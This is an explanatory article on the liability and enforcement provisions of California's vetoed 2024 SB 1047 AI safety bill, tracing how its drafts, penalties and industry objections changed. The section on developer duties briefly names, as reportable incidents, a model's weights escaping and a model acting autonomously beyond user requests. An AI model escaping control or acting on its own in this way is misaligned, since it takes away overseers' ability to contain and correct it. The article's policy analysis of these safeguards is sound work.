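# The liability provisions of California's SB 1047 and the dispute over them

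## What SB 1047 was and how liability works in California

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. It would have required the companies that train these models to guard against extreme harms, such as a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon. The state's Attorney General could have sued companies that broke the rules. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so no court ever applied it. The final version is the enrolled bill, the text that both houses approved and sent to the governor (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). Earlier drafts differ from it on several points that matter for liability.

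### Purpose and backers

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In Sacramento, sponsors are outside groups that back a bill and campaign for it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which is tied to the Action Fund, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Three other Democratic senators, Roth, Susan Rubio and Stern, joined Wiener as coauthors.

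In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Senator Scott Wiener's office warned of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the development of chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, and automated crime. These were mostly dangers of future models. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, Wiener accepted that existing models did not yet have such capabilities. He argued that safety tests had turned up warning signs and that substantially larger models might have them.

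Wiener also defended acting at the state level. He told the committee that joint action by the White House and Congress was in doubt, and that California was better placed than any other state to step in. He presented the bill's duties as modest because the largest companies had already promised much the same. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had told the White House that they would test their systems' security internally and externally before release. Those promises were voluntary, but a statute would have let the state sue a company for breaking them.

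### Which models, which companies, which harms

The bill's main duties applied only to a *covered model*. Until 2027 that meant a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer estimated the cost, counting only computing power at average cloud prices when training began, and the estimate had to be reasonable. Wiener said the largest models in early 2024 had used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The draft then before the committee had no dollar figure and also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations.

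Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, would also have produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set both computing thresholds by regulation and revised them every year. The dollar amounts would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation.

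The *developer* was whoever did the original training or the large-scale fine-tuning. The term covered individuals, companies and other private groups, but not government bodies. A startup that built a product on someone else's model was not a developer, nor was a hobbyist who made small adjustments to one.

SB 1047 extended several of a developer's duties to *covered model derivatives*. A derivative was a copy of a covered model that was unmodified, modified after training by some means other than fine-tuning, combined with other software, or fine-tuned with too little computing power to make it a new covered model. Some of the developer's duties applied even to copies outside its control, so the definition mattered greatly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

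Under the enrolled text, a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. At a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, the ceiling of 3 × 10^25 operations works out at $30 million. Read literally, the clause covers fine-tuning that costs between $10 million and $30 million but excludes cheaper fine-tuning, which a person stripping the safeguards out of a downloaded model would probably use. This looks like a drafting error, because an untouched copy would be a derivative while a cheaply altered one would not. It is hard to say how much the error would have mattered, because the bill also applied to harm that the covered model itself had "materially enabled", and a court might have used that provision to deal with a cheap fine-tune.

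The harms in question were *critical harms*. The California Legislature recognized four kinds:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
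- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The last of these is a catch-all, and a court would have had to decide what counted as comparable. The bill's definitions also set no number for "mass casualties". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, told the committee that the $500 million figure was remarkably high and that a developer would struggle to assess it in early testing. It wanted the threshold removed, so that a model able to help with attacks on infrastructure would need precautions regardless of the likely cost of the damage, but the figure stayed in the bill.

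The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, such as the contents of a public textbook. It excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model had not contributed materially to what the software could do. The developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm.

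### What developers had to do

The bill required a developer to do most of the work before training a model. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and adopt a *safety and security protocol*, a written plan for managing the risk of critical harm. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, explain how they accounted for later modifications by other people, and give the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential material, and the Attorney General could ask for the full version.

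In the spring, the Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill's shutdown duty as requiring a "kill switch" for a covered model and all its copies and derivatives, on every computer and storage device. No company could do that to a model that other people had already downloaded. The enrolled bill narrowed the duty to training and the models and derivatives the developer still controlled.

Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

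Other duties continued after release. The bill required a senior officer to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General each year and, from 2026, an outside auditor to check the company's compliance annually. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft or escape of a model's parameters, the failure of an important control, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. An event counted as a safety incident only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The bill also protected employees who took concerns to the state and required operators of large computing clusters to identify their biggest customers.

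### Suits by victims and suits by the state

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to disable a hospital's network and a patient dies. The patient's family could bring a private suit against the criminal over their own loss, and might also sue the company that trained the model. The Attorney General, by contrast, sues on the public's behalf because somebody has broken a statute, and the state need not have suffered a loss itself.

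The two kinds of plaintiff usually want different remedies. *Damages* are money paid to the injured person in proportion to the injury. A California court may add punitive damages if the defendant acted with oppression, fraud or malice. A *civil penalty* goes to the state, and a statute sets its amount or upper limit, so it can be much larger or smaller than the victim's loss. Unlike a criminal fine, it involves no conviction. An *injunction* is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as an order to withdraw a model from sale. Of the three, only the injunction is used mainly to prevent harm. The enrolled bill let the Attorney General seek all of these remedies, with conditions on the civil penalties.

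The family in the example would not have needed SB 1047. Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person, except to the extent that the injured person's own carelessness was to blame. Under this law of *negligence*, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, and that the failure caused an actual injury. The section has no threshold of computing power or cost and no exception for software companies. AI developers were subject to it before Wiener introduced his bill and remained so after the veto.

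The bill left that law in place. Its duties were in addition to existing ones, and the Legislature specified that they did not limit any right or remedy under other law. Wiener's side plainly expected private suits to continue. The draft that the Senate committee examined in April would have required a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to prepare model jury instructions for suits by people injured by a covered model's hazardous capabilities.

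### Why add enforcement by the state

The main argument concerns timing, since a negligence claim exists only after somebody has been hurt. That is tolerable for ordinary products, because manufacturers learn what to fix from the first few lawsuits, before most of the damage is done. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen would not be preceded by a few small cases. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as arguing that rules for frontier AI will almost certainly come too late if governments wait for concrete harms.

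A related difficulty is that a company cannot pay out more than it and its insurers have. If a disaster would bankrupt it several times over, the threat of damages gives it no added reason to prevent the losses beyond what it could pay. Rules that apply earlier, while the company is solvent and the model is still on its own computers, do not depend on its ability to pay for a catastrophe.

A claimant would also have to prove what a careful developer would have done, in a field with few settled practices, and would often have to trace the harm back to the developer through a criminal who used the model. A published protocol, records of repeatable tests and a yearly audit would have given a court something to measure the company's conduct against. That evidence would probably have helped private claimants as well as the state.

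The bill also aimed to give developers legal certainty, but it is less clear that it would have done so. The committee's staff, though broadly sympathetic, thought the April draft arguably too vague. They noted that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, the part of the law that includes negligence, but that it appeared in so many of the bill's definitions that people might struggle to interpret them. Later drafts changed the standard of care but still used the word "reasonable".

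Unlike private suits, state enforcement depends on an Attorney General with the staff and the will to bring a case, and under SB 1047 it would have covered only a handful of models and a narrow class of disasters. A small firm that lost $5 million to a badly tested AI product would have had to rely on other law, including negligence and the terms of its contract. The bill is best read as an addition to existing law for the most extreme risks. Its drafts differed on how early the state could step in and which remedies it could seek.

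### Versions and votes

LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), a record of the bill's progress, shows eight rounds of amendment by 3 July, and more followed in August. The official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that later versions dropped the Frontier Model Division. LegiScan and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) both give the Senate's May vote as 32–1. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the Assembly's August vote as 49–15 on the day, but the official roll call in the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) is 48–16.

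- **7 February 2024:** Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate.
- **20 March:** He amends it for the first time.
- **2 April:** The Senate Judiciary Committee approves it, 9–0, with amendments.
- **23 April:** The Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves it, 11–0.
- **16 May:** The Senate Appropriations Committee approves it, 5–0, with amendments.
- **21 May:** The Senate passes it, 32–1.
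- **18 June:** The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves it, 8–0, with amendments.
- **2 July:** The Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it, 9–1, and a new version follows the next day.
- **August:** Amendments in the Assembly remove the Frontier Model Division and rewrite the enforcement provisions.
- **28 August:** The Assembly passes the bill, 48–16.
- **29 August:** The Senate approves the Assembly's version.
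- **29 September:** Governor Newsom vetoes it.

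## The enforcement provisions from February to July 2024

In the earliest drafts, whether the state could sue a developer depended largely on a judgment the developer made before it began training a model. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, called this judgment a *positive safety determination*. A developer that could make one was exempt from most of the bill's duties, so the state had few grounds to sue it. Other developers had to take a long list of precautions, and the Attorney General could seek penalties against those that did not.

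### The positive safety determination

The developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a *hazardous capability* or might come close to having one. A model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to cause a critical harm that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The developer also had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and consider what others might do to the model after training, such as giving it new tools or removing its safeguards. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it.

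Safeguards would therefore have done little to help a model qualify for a positive determination. Suppose a model could give useful help with a biological weapon, but its developer had trained it to refuse. A later user might remove the refusals, so the developer could hardly rule out the capability. The bill also let a developer make the determination if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than either a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or another model with a positive determination. This route would mainly have covered models that performed poorly despite using a great deal of computing power, and models that followed a stronger one already judged safe.

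A developer that made the determination would have had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state office. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime. Even so, the certification attached a criminal penalty to a forecast about a system that nobody had yet built.

A developer that could not make the determination before training could still train the model, but it first had to take much the same precautions that the final bill would require of every developer. After training, it had to test the model and consider again whether it could make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It then had to certify its compliance every year.

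On 20 March Wiener added a rule for honest mistakes. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as amended on 8 April, treated a developer that made a good-faith error in its determination as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had taken the precautions it had skipped. The 30-day limit made the rule narrow, because some dangerous abilities become apparent only once many people are using a model.

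An "unreasonable" determination gave a developer no protection. A determination was unreasonable if it was wrong because the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk was foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, or by the Frontier Model Division, the US AI Safety Institute or a testing body that either of them cited. A developer that released its model on the basis of such a determination would have been in violation for every precaution it had skipped. The draft did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so a company could have broken the rules by missing a weakness that it had no way of learning about. If nobody had yet found the danger, the determination would have been wrong but not unreasonable, and by implication the developer would have kept its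 protection.

### The "catch-22" objection

A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the sequence was impossible to follow. The staff analysis for the 2 April hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), quotes the coalition's complaint of a "perpetual catch-22": a developer had to train a model to test it, but the bill forbade training until the developer had declared the model safe.

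The committee's staff answered that the coalition had misread the bill. The bill required a developer to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination, and a developer that concluded it could not could still train once its protections were in place. The staff expected that most developers would be unable to make a positive safety determination before training.

The staff were right about the wording, but their answer left the pre-training determination with little practical use, since they expected few companies to be able to make one. Another clause in the draft, which the coalition's quoted complaint did not mention, did bar a developer from starting training if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The coalition's argument would have been stronger against this clause,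 which also required a prediction about a model that did not yet exist.

### The limited duty exemption and its removal

On 16 April Wiener renamed the determination and made it optional, changes that the California Senate (2024) recorded as the author's own amendments. In the California Legislature's text of that date, a developer "may" decide whether a model qualifies for a *limited duty exemption*, where the earlier drafts had "shall". The new name described the determination's effect more plainly, since it had always released a model from most of the bill's duties. The test for qualifying stayed the same.

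The 16 April text also extended the penalty of perjury to the annual certification of compliance, which a chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested aligning the bill's certifications with the one required before training. The change meant that the perjury provision also covered companies that never claimed an exemption.

These amendments largely answered the catch-22 objection, because a developer could now ignore the exemption and take the precautions instead. The Chamber of Commerce still made the same argument to the Assembly in June, updated with the new terms. By then Wiener had also softened the test. The bill's 5 June text required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance", short of certainty, that a model had no hazardous capability, instead of excluding the possibility of one. The text also resolved a conflict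 between two of the earlier rules by providing that a good-faith error reported on time did not make an exemption unreasonable.

The exemption was removed two weeks later. In their analysis for the 18 June hearing, staff of the California Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee thought it confusing to ask developers to assess a model before it existed, and quoted the Chamber's objection in support. They also argued that the exemption was inconsistent with the rest of the bill, because it makes little sense to excuse some models entirely if models above a certain size are inherently risky. Wiener accepted the removal at the hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript.

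The point about consistency was the stronger of the two. A developer could seek the exemption before training or afterwards, when it had a model to test. But letting a company exempt itself from nearly all its duties left a large gap in a bill about catastrophic risk.

Removing the exemption both helped and hurt developers. Their executives no longer had to swear to a forecast about an untrained model, but no company training a covered model could now escape the bill's duties. The rule on good-faith errors disappeared along with the exemption, and the July text did not replace it. A developer that made an honest mistake would have had to rely on the word "reasonable" in the description of its duties and on a court's freedom to set a low penalty.

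The committee's amendments changed what counted as a violation in other ways too:

- They replaced the language of hazardous capabilities with that of unreasonable risk, so a developer's safeguards could now count in its favor.
- They dropped the bar on starting to train, and kept only a bar on use and release.
- They strengthened that bar. Earlier drafts told developers to "refrain" from a dangerous release, which the committee's staff thought might only oblige a company to try. The new wording prohibited it.
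- They closed a loophole for copies. Most of the duties had not applied to "derivative" models, and an unmodified copy was a derivative, so a developer could have copied its own model onto other computers and claimed to be exempt.

### The first enforcement clause

Until July, the Attorney General's power to sue rested on a single clause, which changed in several respects during the spring. The 8 April version used the words "shall commence", which required the Attorney General to bring a civil action if the office had reasonable cause to believe that somebody was violating the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff nevertheless described the clause as an authorization.

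The court could then order preventive relief, from a temporary injunction to deletion of the model and its trained parameters. It could award damages to "persons aggrieved" by the violation and order a full shutdown of the model. It could also impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and up to 30 percent for any later violation.

The bill also required courts to disregard a corporate structure if affiliated companies had set it up to limit liability unreasonably and it would frustrate recovery. The court then had to hold the companies *jointly and severally* liable, so the state could collect the whole sum from any one of them. The 8 April text made any group of defendants jointly and severally liable for penalties, whether or not they were affiliated, but that provision had been removed by 5 June.

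Other changes made by 5 June mostly favored developers. The bill now provided that the Attorney General "may" sue, and only after finding a violation. For violations before 1 January 2026, courts could not impose penalties or order the deletion of a model, and they could order a shutdown only if the model posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could not award damages for violations before 1 July 2025. One change, which allowed punitive damages, was unfavorable to developers.

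The 5 June draft changed the basis for calculating the penalty. The percentages stayed the same, but they now applied to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices at the time of training. This was probably less than the full cost of development, which could include data, failed experiments and equipment. It was also easier to check, because an outsider can estimate it from roughly how much computing power a model took, while only the company knows what it spent on development. The same draft introduced the $100 million threshold for covered models and calculated it in much the same way, so one estimate could be used for both. The Assembly committee's summary of 18 June still gave the penalty as a share of development cost "excluding labor".

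### The rewritten clause of 3 July

Wiener had promised the Assembly Privacy Committee that he would work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to restructure enforcement. The California Legislature's 3 July text replaced the old clause with a list of unlawful acts. The list covered a developer's failure to comply with *any* of its safety duties, with the rules protecting employees who report problems, or with a requirement to publish a uniform schedule of prices for access to its model. It also covered failures by operators of large computing clusters to meet their own duties.

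The list made the law's breadth more obvious but did not widen it much, because the old clause had already covered anybody "violating this chapter". Under the July text, a developer acted unlawfully if it took more than ten business days to send the Frontier Model Division a revised safety protocol, or if it failed to publish a price list. In principle, either violation could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training. A court could have set a small penalty for a minor violation, and the Attorney General could have declined to sue, but the text contained no guidance for either on how to tell serious violations from minor ones. It also did not explain what counted as a separate violation, although a second one tripled the maximum penalty.

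The penalty formula fit some defendants badly. It based penalties only on the cost of training "the covered model", but a cluster operator that failed to check a customer's identity might never have trained a model, so a court would have had to decide whose model the phrase meant.

Several provisions in the July clause were new:

- The Labor Commissioner, a state official who enforces employment law, could sue over the rules protecting employees.
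- The state could recover its legal costs.
- A contract term that waived liability for a violation, or shifted it to somebody else in exchange for access to the developer's products, was void. A developer could not have used its terms of service to make customers pay for its own breaches.
- The dates before which courts could not award damages or order a deletion disappeared, and only the civil penalty kept its start date of 1 January 2026.

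The July text also eased the rules on outside audits. The 20 June version would have required a developer, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The July version instead required an annual audit and a report listing any failures to comply.

### Whether penalties had ever required harm

In the versions from March to July that can be checked, the enforcement clause made harm a condition of certain court orders but not of civil penalties. The 8 April text applies the condition to relief granted "pursuant to this paragraph", and that paragraph covers only preventive relief. The civil penalty is in a separate paragraph that has no such condition. The texts of 5 June and 20 June have the same structure, and the July text also limits the condition to the paragraph on court orders.

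The committee summaries make it harder to see when each remedy was available. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff listed preventive orders, damages and shutdown orders, then wrote that "these remedies" were available only in response to harm or an imminent risk. The Assembly committee's staff repeated the passage almost word for word in June. Both summaries introduce the civil penalty in the next sentence, outside that condition, but a quick reader could easily think the condition applies to it too. The summaries were also wrong about shutdown orders and damages, as the bill's wording shows.

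| Did the text require harm or an imminent risk? | 8 April | 5 and 20 June | 3 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | No | No | No |
| Order to delete the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order to shut the model down | No | Only for violations before 2026 | Yes |
| Damages | No separate condition | No separate condition | No separate condition |

Damages presuppose a loss, so the lack of a separate harm requirement made little difference to them. The spring drafts let a court shut down a model over a violation that had harmed nobody. The July text removed that power but still allowed penalties without harm. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a page on the bill's campaign site, later confirmed this reading of the penalties by presenting a harm requirement for them as a new concession.

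The harm needed for an order was also far smaller than a critical harm. The April text used only the word "harm". By June it listed death or bodily harm to another person, harm to property, and theft of property, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety, and the July version was almost identical. None of these had a minimum size. Read literally, the July text required only that the developer had broken a rule and that the model had caused harm, not that the violation had caused the harm. A judge would presumably have hesitated to order the deletion of a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars over harm unrelated to the violation.

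The July rules reversed the usual roles of penalties and injunctions. Before any harm or imminent danger, the state's main remedy was a penalty. It could seek one from a developer that had never written a safety protocol, but it could not readily get an order requiring the developer to write one. The Attorney General might have relied on the July clause's closing words, "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", but judges tend to resist using general words to get around a specific limit.

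### Model jury instructions and suits by injured people

None of these enforcement clauses gave injured people a right to sue under the bill. Yet the 8 April text provided for model jury instructions, which explain to jurors the legal questions they must decide, for suits by injured people. The Frontier Model Division was to submit proposed instructions to the Judicial Council, the body that sets policy for California's courts. The drafters must therefore have had suits under existing law in mind, above all for negligence.

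The division had to consider, among other things, how rigorous the developer's safety protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how good the developer's safeguards and tests were. It also had to consider how carefully the developer had investigated its model's risks, and whether following its own protocol might have prevented the particular harm. A jury would ask the same questions in a negligence case. A developer with a strong protocol and good records could have used these factors in its defense.

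By 5 June the instructions were for "actions involving violations" of the bill's safety duties. They no longer mentioned injured individuals, and the Judicial Council could adopt them at its discretion. The 3 July text rewrote the factors. The division had to incorporate every action the bill required of a developer and explain how its own regulations fitted in. The text kept the comparison with other developers' protocols but dropped the question of whether compliance might have avoided the harm. The list now resembled a guide to deciding whether a company had broken the statute.

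Private claimants kept their rights under other law after that change. California law can presume that a defendant was negligent if it violated a safety statute and the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. A family suing over a death could have argued that the developer's breach of SB 1047 showed a lack of due care, and instructions on how to identify a breach would have been useful in that trial.

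Earlier drafts allowed damages "to persons aggrieved", so a suit by the Attorney General could compensate the people a violation had hurt. The July version entitled the Attorney General to recover "monetary damages" but did not specify who would receive them.

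## Objections from industry and open-source developers, and the replies

Trade associations opposed SB 1047 from the spring of 2024, and venture capital firms, Meta and OpenAI joined them over the summer. Wiener kept amending the bill, so some of their objections were accurate for one draft but not the next. Some of Wiener's descriptions of the bill also did not match its text.

### Liability for other people's misuse

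The California Chamber of Commerce argued in April that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, not automatically with a developer who could not foresee or block every conceivable use of a model. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would require developers to guard against "every conceivable harm", including harm by third parties.

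People make the same argument about general-purpose tools. An engine can power an ambulance or a getaway car, but people don't generally expect its manufacturer to pay for a robbery. The manufacturer doesn't choose the use and can't supervise it, and criminal law already deals with the robber. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that federal law already punishes people who make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, so it saw little benefit in a bill aimed at the technology.

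The comparison with engines is weaker for the harms in SB 1047. Prison does little to deter an attacker who expects to die or lives beyond the reach of American courts, and almost no individual could pay for $500 million of damage. An engine maker also cannot build an engine that won't run for robbers. An AI developer can at least test whether a model helps with pathogens and train it to decline, although a determined user may be able to undo that training. Under existing California law, a manufacturer can be liable for injuries from the misuse of a defective product if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and a foreseeable crime by somebody else does not necessarily excuse a careless defendant.

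Under each draft of the bill, the Attorney General had to show that the developer had broken one of its rules, so CalChamber was wrong that liability would fall on developers "automatically". In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, published on 20 May 2024, Wiener wrote that he had rejected automatic liability for damage, along with state licensing and lawsuits by members of the public. CalChamber was right, however, that the safety duties fell almost entirely on developers, and that some of them required a company to anticipate what strangers might do with its model.

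Wiener and the investors also disagreed about whether the bill created new liability. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter sent on 1 July to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup incubator Y Combinator, Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer. He argued that the bill's own liability was much narrower because only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". But the bill did not require a catastrophe before the Attorney General could sue, and the draft in print that day allowed civil penalties even for violations that had harmed nobody.

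Andreessen Horowitz replied that software companies face little liability under existing law, because contracts usually govern the use of software and courts then tend to bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. But that rule does not bar claims over deaths, injuries or damaged property, which SB 1047 mainly addresses. The firm's argument that the state's remedies were new was stronger. Under existing law, private plaintiffs could not demand a penalty based on a model's training cost, or sue a developer for lacking a safety protocol when nobody had been harmed.

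### Causation and public information

Much of the argument about misuse depended on how closely a model had to be connected with an attack. The spring drafts counted a harm only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. Staff of the Assembly Privacy Committee thought this excluded too much. They wrote that the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. Wiener and the sponsors said they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee's June amendments therefore replaced the test with an exclusion for harm from publicly accessible information.

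The staff admitted that the new wording was imperfect. It gave AI developers some of the protection that federal law gives websites hosting other people's material. It did not address online information that another advanced AI had originally produced, and it did not account for how hard the information was to find or understand.

The August amendments dealt with the last two problems. Under the enrolled bill, the exclusion applied only to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that it would count as a critical harm if a model synthesized obscure virology papers as skillfully as an expert and somebody used the result to release a bioweapon. Wiener had drawn a similar distinction in May when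 he wrote that a search engine can already tell people how to make a bomb, but that designing a novel biological weapon and a plan to deploy it is very different.

The exclusion covered only information, so it would not have helped the developer of a model that carried out a cyberattack itself. But it might have grown over time, because the bill ruled out only covered models as alternative sources. A chatbot below the bill's thresholds could arguably have counted as one. If it gave the same instructions to anyone who asked, harm from those instructions might then have been excluded.

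In August Wiener also changed "caused or enabled" to "caused or materially enabled". A model that gave trivial help might have "enabled" an attack under the old wording. The bill's defenders explained the new phrase in slightly different ways. Calvin wrote that a developer would not be responsible if the attacker gained nothing from its model and could just as easily have made a dangerous one from scratch. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the attack would not have happened without it.

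Suppose an attacker could have built a weapon alone in three years but needed only six months with the model. Under Calvin's explanation, the developer would probably be liable, because the model helped a great deal. A strict but-for test might not make the developer liable if the attacker would have kept going without the model. The enrolled bill did not define "materially", so the courts would have had to choose between the two readings.

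### Open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, monitor how people use them or fix faults in other people's copies. Critics therefore argued that no company could safely release weights if the state held it responsible for what happened next. Y Combinator warned that the shutdown and testing rules "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Andreessen Horowitz wrote in an open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI", according to Fortune (2024). Kevin McKinley, state policy manager at Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, told the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the company agreed with Wiener's goals but remained concerned about innovation, particularly in open source. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and university laboratories, also published a statement against the bill, according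 to the opponents' newsletter From the New World.

The objection was clearest on the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Wiener maintained that this requirement had never applied to copies outside a developer's control, but the early wording was hard to follow. The 5 June text covered copies held by the original developer "or a person that operates a computing cluster", which could have included copies that other people ran on rented machines. It then exempted models distributed under standard licenses, in wording that CalChamber called unnecessarily difficult to interpret.

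The June amendments shortened the definition to cover "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz noticed that "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, and concluded that a developer had to be able to shut down a covered model anywhere. The firm read the grammar correctly, but the practical effect was probably small, because an unmodified copy was itself a derivative and the control limit therefore already applied to every downloaded copy. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text, applied the limit to covered models as well.

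The firm also feared that hackers would exploit a kill switch as they would a backdoor in encryption software. The June amendments had already reduced that danger. According to the Assembly committee's staff, the amendments let a developer build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, so the downloadable files would not need to contain a switch. CalChamber worried that incident reporting would force developers to monitor every downstream use. The enrolled bill required reports only on incidents affecting the covered model or derivatives that the developer controlled.

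The open-source objection was strong on this point because the duties on safeguards, traceability and dangerous releases still applied to derivatives without any such limit. A developer therefore had to consider what others might make from its weights.

The Assembly committee's staff supported the bill but provided the most useful evidence for this objection. The original developer stayed responsible for a model until somebody else fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed for a new model to be covered. The staff doubted that anyone could guarantee a model's safety under any amount of fine-tuning below that threshold. OpenAI had reported that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). Leaked figures, which the staff warned might be unreliable, suggested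 that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. The staff's remedy was to let the state revise the threshold from 2027.

The staff had identified a real difference between open and closed models, though "guarantee" was too strong a word for a bill that asked for reasonable precautions. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban accounts and repair a safeguard that fails. Once the weights are public, the developer has to rely on protections that others may be able to remove cheaply. If a model could help with a mass-casualty weapon whenever its refusals failed, the bill might have allowed its developer to sell supervised access but not to publish the weights.

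Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill would treat some open models less favorably than closed ones, and that its supposed benefits for open source, such as an advisory committee and a seat on the oversight board, would not have protected a developer in court. Y Combinator's "de facto ban" was an exaggeration, because developers could still have released models that posed no unreasonable risk. According to Wiener, no publicly released model in mid-2024 was even large enough for the bill to cover. His statement in May that open source was "largely protected" was fair, but he went too far in July when he wrote that the bill "does nothing to stifle" open-source development.

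### Startups and academics

ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 technology companies signed Y Combinator's letter. Wiener answered that the bill did not cover startups, because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

The bill did not exempt small or young companies, so a startup that spent over $100 million on computing power for one sufficiently large model would have counted as a developer. Andreessen Horowitz observed that several of its startups had raised well over that amount to train their models. But the bill counted only the computing cost of a single model, and a company that raises $100 million also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

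The firm found a gap in the fine-tuning rule. Under the July text, fine-tuning a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations made it a new covered model, regardless of the cost. Such a run would still have been expensive in 2024, but as computing became cheaper, the rule would have covered smaller and smaller businesses.

Two of its other claims misread the bill. It warned that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, because the definition of a derivative had no minimum cost. But the safety duties applied to developers, and making a derivative did not make someone a developer. The firm also counted at least three existing models above the 3 × 10^25 threshold, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, as evidence that the bill would soon cover many companies. But it was counting the computation used in the models' original training, for which the threshold was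 10^26. The lower threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

The letter also objected that the Frontier Model Division could change the thresholds without constraint. The bill let the Division change the computing thresholds, but the changes had to reflect scientific evidence and apply to the models that posed the greatest risk. The Division could not change the $100 million figure.

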